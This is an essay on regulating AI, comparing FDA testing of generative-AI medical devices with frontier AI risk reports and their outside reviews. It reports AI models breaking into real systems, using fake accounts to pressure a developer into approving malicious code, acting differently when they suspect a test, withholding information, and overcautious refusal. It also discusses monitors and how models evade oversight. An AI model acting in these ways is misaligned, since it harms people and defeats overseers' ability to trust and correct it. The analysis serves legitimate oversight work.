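- A device that carries out several steps by itself also has to plan safely, notice when a tool fails and stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible.

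A device can also fail by being too cautious. One that refuses reasonable questions performs poorly on scope. Sending everybody to hospital causes unnecessary care and anxiety, and people may stop trusting the device, as the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains.

The FDA accepts that such benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real patients, so it would add what it calls clinical confirmation. In the lightest version, a company runs the device on past patients' questions. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic but its outputs do not affect care. Companies could also hire actors to play patients, ask clinicians to judge how the device handled real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA would not always require one.

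After release, the company might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if this monitoring is strong.

### Does anyone have to explain the model?

None of the ten competencies concerns how the model computes its answers. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that with generative AI "we're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood".

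The FDA does want to know more about the models that device makers get from other companies. It proposes a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a language model would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to. According to Innolitics, the file would include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, test results for different groups, and a commitment to announce updates. Most of this information concerns provenance, and some concerns validation. The file would help with the problem BIO raised about the drug draft, that sponsors cannot hand over what their vendors keep secret. But the FDA wonders why developers would volunteer, given their "limited incentive to disclose".

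The FDA comes closest to addressing explanation when it considers whether users know enough to check an output themselves. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to an existing rule on software that supports doctors' decisions, under which it matters whether the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A guideline and a blood result could supply that basis without revealing anything about the network. Patients at home usually cannot do this review, which is one reason the FDA may rate devices for patients as riskier.

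### An examination for a symptom checker

The FDA gives no pass marks, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that tells adults whether to go to an emergency department, book an appointment or look after themselves at home. It directs action, a wrong answer can kill, and the user is a patient, so it sits high on the grid. An examination might look like this:

| Competency | Test cases | Pass mark |
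|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | 1,000 conversations, ten for each of 100 kinds of emergency, some with the decisive symptom mentioned late | Upper end of the 95% interval for missed emergencies below 2% |
| Avoiding false alarms | 1,000 conversations about minor complaints | At most 15% sent to an emergency department |
| Staying within scope | 400 attempts to extract a prescription, and 400 questions it should answer | At most 4 prescriptions and 20 refusals |
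| Consistency | 200 cases, each in ten wordings | Same advice for all ten wordings in 95% of cases |
| Different groups of patients | The 1,000 emergencies retold in plainer language and in several dialects | Miss rate at most one percentage point higher in any version |

Suppose the chatbot misses ten of the 1,000 emergencies. Its miss rate is 1.0%, with an interval from 0.5% to 1.8%, so it passes the first test. The interval should be wider, because conversations about the same kind of emergency resemble one another. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would also pass the first test but fail the second.

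Choosing the 2% limit is harder than doing the arithmetic. Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA discusses how to test these devices but not how a company should derive its acceptance criteria, which arguably comes first. The agency does suggest comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". If the median doctor missed 3% of the same emergencies, the company could argue for a limit of 3%, but it would first have to test doctors on the same conversations.

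### Emergencies that were not on the paper

The main objection to the approach is that passing the examination may not predict how the device behaves on cases unlike those it was tested on. Medical boards also examine doctors on a small sample of diseases, but doctors then practice under supervision for years before working alone, and the boards have long experience of how graduates turn out, which nobody has for language models.

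Suppose 95% of real emergencies belong to the 100 kinds in the examination, and the chatbot misses 1% of those. The other 5% belong to kinds that nobody thought to include, and it misses 30% of them. Its true miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

which is above the 2% that the examination seemed to rule out. Adding more conversations about the same 100 kinds would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

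A model can also do well when tested alone but fail to help the people who use it. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people, some of whom could consult a language model. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but the people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than those without a model. Those models are now old, but the result still supports the FDA's plan to confirm benchmark results with people.

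Defenders of the approach reply that supervision and monitoring compensate for the gap. Shadow deployment could help before any patient is at risk. In 20,000 calls to a nurse-run telephone line, 1% of them emergencies, the chatbot would miss about five of the 200 emergencies. Five misses are too few to measure the miss rate well, but about three of them would be of untested kinds, and a clinician who read the transcripts might notice the pattern.

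Monitoring after release can easily miss this fault. Repeated benchmarks leave out the same cases as before, and drift monitoring detects changes, whereas this fault was there from the start. The remaining safeguard is for clinicians to read real conversations. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, 1% of them about emergencies, it will miss about 15 emergencies of untested kinds each month. Clinicians who read 500 random conversations a month have a 7% chance of seeing at least one of these missed emergencies in a given month and a 59% chance over a year, by which time the chatbot will have wrongly reassured about 180 people. They could concentrate on conversations that mention alarming symptoms, but the untested emergencies may be the ones whose symptoms nobody recognised as alarming.

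Explaining how the model works internally could help here, for instance by showing whether the chatbot responds to a general pattern of deterioration or to a list of phrases. Current methods cannot support either conclusion without further tests.

### Who would do the watching?

Innolitics, a consultancy, supports letting companies submit less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of a device, while monitoring continues for as long as people use it. Innolitics sells services to companies that would save money under this arrangement. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

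The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to answer for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be" and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

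Industry may resist tighter monitoring requirements. MedTech Dive reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request, opposed new universal monitoring requirements and preferred existing quality rules. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before release and companies then won lighter monitoring, patients would have less protection both before and after release.

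Regulators in both countries are nevertheless moving towards more oversight after release. US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Jessica Paulsen, who leads on AI and software at the UK's MHRA, called for a "more proportionate, lifecycle-based approach" and close collaboration with the FDA, in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Also in October, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

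### One broad examination or many narrow tests

Judging each use separately would give much stronger evidence. To rule out a miss rate above 2% for one kind of emergency, the company would need 183 conversations about it without a single miss, since 0.98¹⁸³ is just under 0.025. For 100 kinds, it would need 18,300 conversations instead of 1,000. The examination has only ten of each kind, and even ten correct answers are compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%. Its results therefore support a claim about the average miss rate across emergencies, but provide little evidence about any one kind, such as heart attacks.

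In return, the examination covers far more for the same effort, including at least a sample of the open-ended conversations that a set of narrow tests would leave out.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) rejects the idea of generalised competency and calls for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. Its examples, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate, are much like those on the FDA's own list, so the disagreement is partly about wording. The substantive issue is whether success at one task may count as evidence about another, and the Chamber is right to be wary of such inferences where a mistake could be fatal.

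A company could combine the two methods by giving the symptom checker the broad examination and then separately testing the ten emergencies in which delay is most dangerous. Those separate tests would take at least 1,830 conversations. Or the company could narrow what the device does, as UpDoc did. If a fixed protocol makes the decisions, a reviewer can read the protocol, and the company mainly has to show that the language model collects the right facts and passes on the right advice.

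## A frontier AI risk report judged by a drug regulator's questions

The maker of a symptom checker can list emergencies and test the software on them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to support the claim that a model with access to an organisation's computers and data will not help to cause a catastrophe, and they have no past catastrophes of this kind to test against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to support this claim in detail. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed it in October.

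### Eight claims about misalignment

The August report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff could use. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic worries most that a misaligned model could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely.

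Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in its February *Risk Report* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) explains that the company raised its estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

The argument consists of eight claims, five of which cover three kinds of misalignment.

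| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is, according to Anthropic | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known from behaviour already observed | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, in some situations only | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, in all situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |

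Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and Claim 8 that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic often reasons that it looked for a problem and did not find one, which is reassuring only if the search would have found it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5% if the company's assessment would detect such misalignment nine times out of ten, but only to about 4% if the model can usually hide it and the assessment would detect it two times out of ten.

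Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining them this way is sound to the extent that the four could fail separately. But the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment are both weak evidence if models can hide what they are doing. Similarly, two toxicity models trained on the same Ames tests could both be wrong for the same reason.

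### Why METR agreed without being reassured

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded, as a best guess, that the risk was indeed low. This judgment was based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

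The two judgements are compatible. A toxicologist might think a drug harmless because the dose is tiny, and still find the safety studies poor. Her view that the drug is harmless would hold only while the dose stayed tiny, and the capabilities of AI models keep rising.

An argument from limited capabilities also needs an upper limit on what the models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and the tests could not establish an upper limit. METR still believed the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and had a little more evidence from Anthropic. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section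 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Opus 4.6 in March, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 has no such record because Anthropic did not release it.

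### The regulators' questions

The FDA would first ask what decision has to be made. The sponsor of Drug A wants to send participants home, and the agency can refuse. Anthropic's report rates models that were already running, and no authority has to accept the rating, so the report is not an application. In February the company assessed its own work and concluded that it passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

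A bad rating also has no fixed consequence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company, one of which is that its current safety policy abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The context of use is harder to state because Anthropic's staff use the models for programming, producing data and long tasks with little supervision, and customers use them for almost anything. So Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm instead, such as sabotage of safety research and interference with decisions in governments. Regulators usually ask whether a model does one job well enough, as PathAI had to show for AIM-NASH, but Anthropic has to show that its models will not do certain things during any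 job.

In the FDA's risk matrix, the decision consequence would be at the highest level. Model influence would depend on how often a person or a monitor would stop a harmful action in time, so METR's doubts about the monitoring raise the model risk, much as a small sample of vials does in the Drug B example.

Independence is also a problem, because Anthropic designed and ran most of the tests. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

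METR's access has improved since then. From October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

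Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. The FDA and the EMA also keep much of what companies send them confidential, but a sponsor cannot stop either agency from reaching a decision or demanding more data. METR has no comparable power.

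The fit is better on documentation, because Anthropic keeps dated change records. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, and three days later the company clarified that its testing had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system, which a reviewer would want to know. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several lapses from the August report, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. An EMA assessor would treat these lapses as a matter of provenance and ask which model versions each one affected.

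Finally, a regulator would ask what happens when the model changes. The EMA qualified one locked version of AIM-NASH. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a broader approach, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also applied to future ones within a stated scope. Anthropic now expects to publish a new report every three to six months, but models change faster than that. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and the August rating does not cover it. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale".

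### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests in which a model could do something disastrous, and it never does. As for Drug A, the upper limit on the true failure rate *p* follows from the chance of such a result, here set at 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives *p* = 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same result. The stricter two-sided intervals used for Drug A would give 0.12%.

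| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day in a million real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

To rule out more than one failure a year at a million tasks a day, the developer would need about 1.1 billion clean tests.

Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 scenarios repeated 30 times, and the model does much the same thing each time, the developer effectively has about 100 tests and the limit is 3%.

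The same arithmetic applies to drugs. Under ICH's guideline on safety data, about 1,500 people in total should have taken a long-term medicine before it is approved. Even if none of them suffers a particular fatal side effect, it could still affect one patient in 500. Regulators accept this risk because the harm reaches patients one at a time, so doctors can report the first cases and the agency can change the label or withdraw the drug. Surveillance after release helps only with failures that people notice and the world can survive. But a single failure of a frontier model might do irreversible damage, and many copies could fail in the same week because they all have the same faults.

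The failure rate for Anthropic's own incidents depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

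Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. A regulator would want the rate among cases where the failure was possible, but nobody knows exactly how many such cases there were.

The scan could also have missed incidents. A first filter passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review. If Claude shares the blind spots of the models under review, it might overlook the same things. PathAI raised a similar doubt when it used AIM-NASH's own maps to choose tissue for testing AIM-NASH. Planting incidents in the transcripts would show how much the scan misses.

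### When the model suspects a test

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases in AISI's test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A blood test gives the same result whether or not the patient knows it is part of a trial, but a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In 2025, experiments by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in models that sometimes took covert actions, such as withholding information from their users. Awareness of being evaluated made these actions rarer, and unawareness made them more common.

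Suppose a model never fails when it suspects it is being tested, and fails in 1% of tasks when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of the 3,000 tests, only the other 120 could reveal the fault, and there is a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) that it passes all of them. If it suspected none, it would almost certainly fail at least one of the 3,000. Passing 120 informative tests leaves a failure rate of up to 2.5% possible, compared with 0.1% for passing 3,000.

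That is close to the worst case, though considering that a task might be a test is weaker than believing it, and a well-behaved model would act the same either way. The 96% rate should be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also considered that it might be in a test in 96% of its real work, the evaluation would represent that work fairly well in this respect. If it rarely did, the test data would come from the wrong population, as when a medical model is tested on patients from a hospital unlike the one where it will be used.

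Suspicion can also be mistaken. In the four incidents, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but the computers they attacked were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

AISI had its own incident when it gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test and the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations fit the results, but they predict different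 behaviour when the models think a setting is real.

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested: in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to study models in ordinary use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, counts monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, alongside audits before deployment. But ordinary use may reveal less about catastrophic risk, because a car emits exhaust on every journey while a model may go years without an opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

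METR had raised the problem in its March review. It thought recognition of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, and the assessment had already missed some minor misbehaviour. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Can evidence from inside the model fill the gap?

If behaviour in tests is unreliable, a reviewer could look for the cause of a failure before it happens. A rare action might come from something permanent in the network, such as a learned aim, that researchers could find without triggering the action. They could also check whether the network contains a sign that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention a test.

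Anthropic tried the second idea with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card, the safety document published with the model in September 2025, describes how the company found patterns of internal activity linked to recognizing tests, suppressed them, and reran some of the tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in some cases, though generally no more than earlier Claude models had.

Such an experiment is more convincing when it finds a problem. If a model fails in none of 3,000 tests normally and in 12 with recognition suppressed, its clean record was partly due to recognition. If it still never fails, it may be well behaved, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong patterns. An EMA assessor would also point out that they tested an altered model, not the locked version.

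The February report on Opus 4.6 gave seven grounds for believing that the model could not undermine its assessment. They included "exploratory interpretability investigations", the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and experiments with deliberately misaligned models. None of the eight claims in the August report is about how the models compute their answers. The tool Anthropic used to describe Opus 4.6's internal activity in words is not yet a main safeguard.

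Developers rely more on what a model writes while it reasons. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI used a monitor that reads this reasoning to estimate how often the model deceived users. The monitor flagged about 2% of GPT-5's answers, compared with about 5% for the older model o3. Anthropic argued in February that Opus 4.6 had little ability to reason without writing its steps down. If that is true of a model, its written reasoning resembles the tissue map in AIM-NASH, an intermediate product needed to reach the final result. But models often leave out what influenced their answers, as the experiment with hints in multiple-choice questions showed.

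Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write what scores well. A reviewer therefore needs provenance, here a record of what the training rewarded, before she can use the reasoning as evidence of mechanism.

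Methods for finding hidden objectives also need validation. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Three successes out of three are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

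Drug regulators gave weight to evidence about mechanism where scientists had independently established the theory behind it, as with structural alerts and the heart-cell equations. Scientists have no comparable theory of what a misaligned aim looks like inside a network. For now, evidence from inside a network can give reasons to worry and suggest further tests, but it cannot provide the missing assurance.

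### Should frontier models need approval like drugs?

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed that developers of general-purpose models should have to pass approval gates, with the burden of proof on them. It also proposed that regulators should have the access and funding to check the evidence throughout a model's life. On this view, the FDA's strength is its power to keep a product off the market, which makes companies produce evidence they would not otherwise collect.

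Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and making a government licence depend on the results. They argue that this system would suit frontier AI badly if it were simply copied from drugs. When one model supports thousands of applications, it is hard to say what the product is. Nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, which might also spread from one system to others, and responsibility is divided among many companies. They don't rule out approval, since regulators could first learn from milder rules while testing methods improve.

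Other critics object to licensing in principle. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing would not keep powerful models from irresponsible developers, because training costs keep falling, and that it would concentrate the market in a few companies. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned the same year that it would slow innovation and protect established firms. The objection that irresponsible developers would still get powerful models is strongest for misuse, since criminals can turn to an unlicensed model, and weaker for misalignment inside a leading company, where the danger comes from that company's own most capable model.

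METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it found the evidence inadequate. An agency that required proof of safety would have had to refuse approval, even if it shared that guess, and the public might have had to wait for useful products that were safe all along. Without such an agency, the company carries on while the evidence remains poor, and the public bears the risk that the guess is wrong.

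The timing of a required safety review also matters, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from internal use. A requirement to prove safety before sale would never have applied to Model 2. A better precedent in drug law is the US rule that a company must apply to the FDA and normally wait 30 days before it first gives an experimental drug to people, long before it can sell the drug. Anthropic does its own review before it deploys a model internally, but no outside authority has to approve the deployment.

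In October 2026 a draft bill from Anthropic leaked. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin objected that it seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. In drug regulation, by contrast, the sponsor has to meet the FDA's standard.

### What auditors have to check in Europe and the United States

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Much of what the code requires is validation. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test setting. Developers should also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. This at least addresses the problem AISI found,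 though the code can't supply a method that works.

Developers must use independent external evaluators as well as their own. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. A drug sponsor that cannot find a laboratory gets no similar exemption.

The code also sets substantial requirements for provenance. Before putting a model on the EU market, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's architecture, training and test results, and on the reasons for considering its risk acceptable. The developer also has to describe conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the limits of a context of use. The developer generally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

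The code does not require a developer to explain how its model reaches an answer, though evaluators should have the access they need, which may include access to the model's internal activity.

The American commitments are much less specific. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An audit of controls would mostly concern provenance, such as whether staff follow the company's procedures and keep complete logs. It would include validation only if the standards required auditors to test whether the controls work, for example with planted failures.
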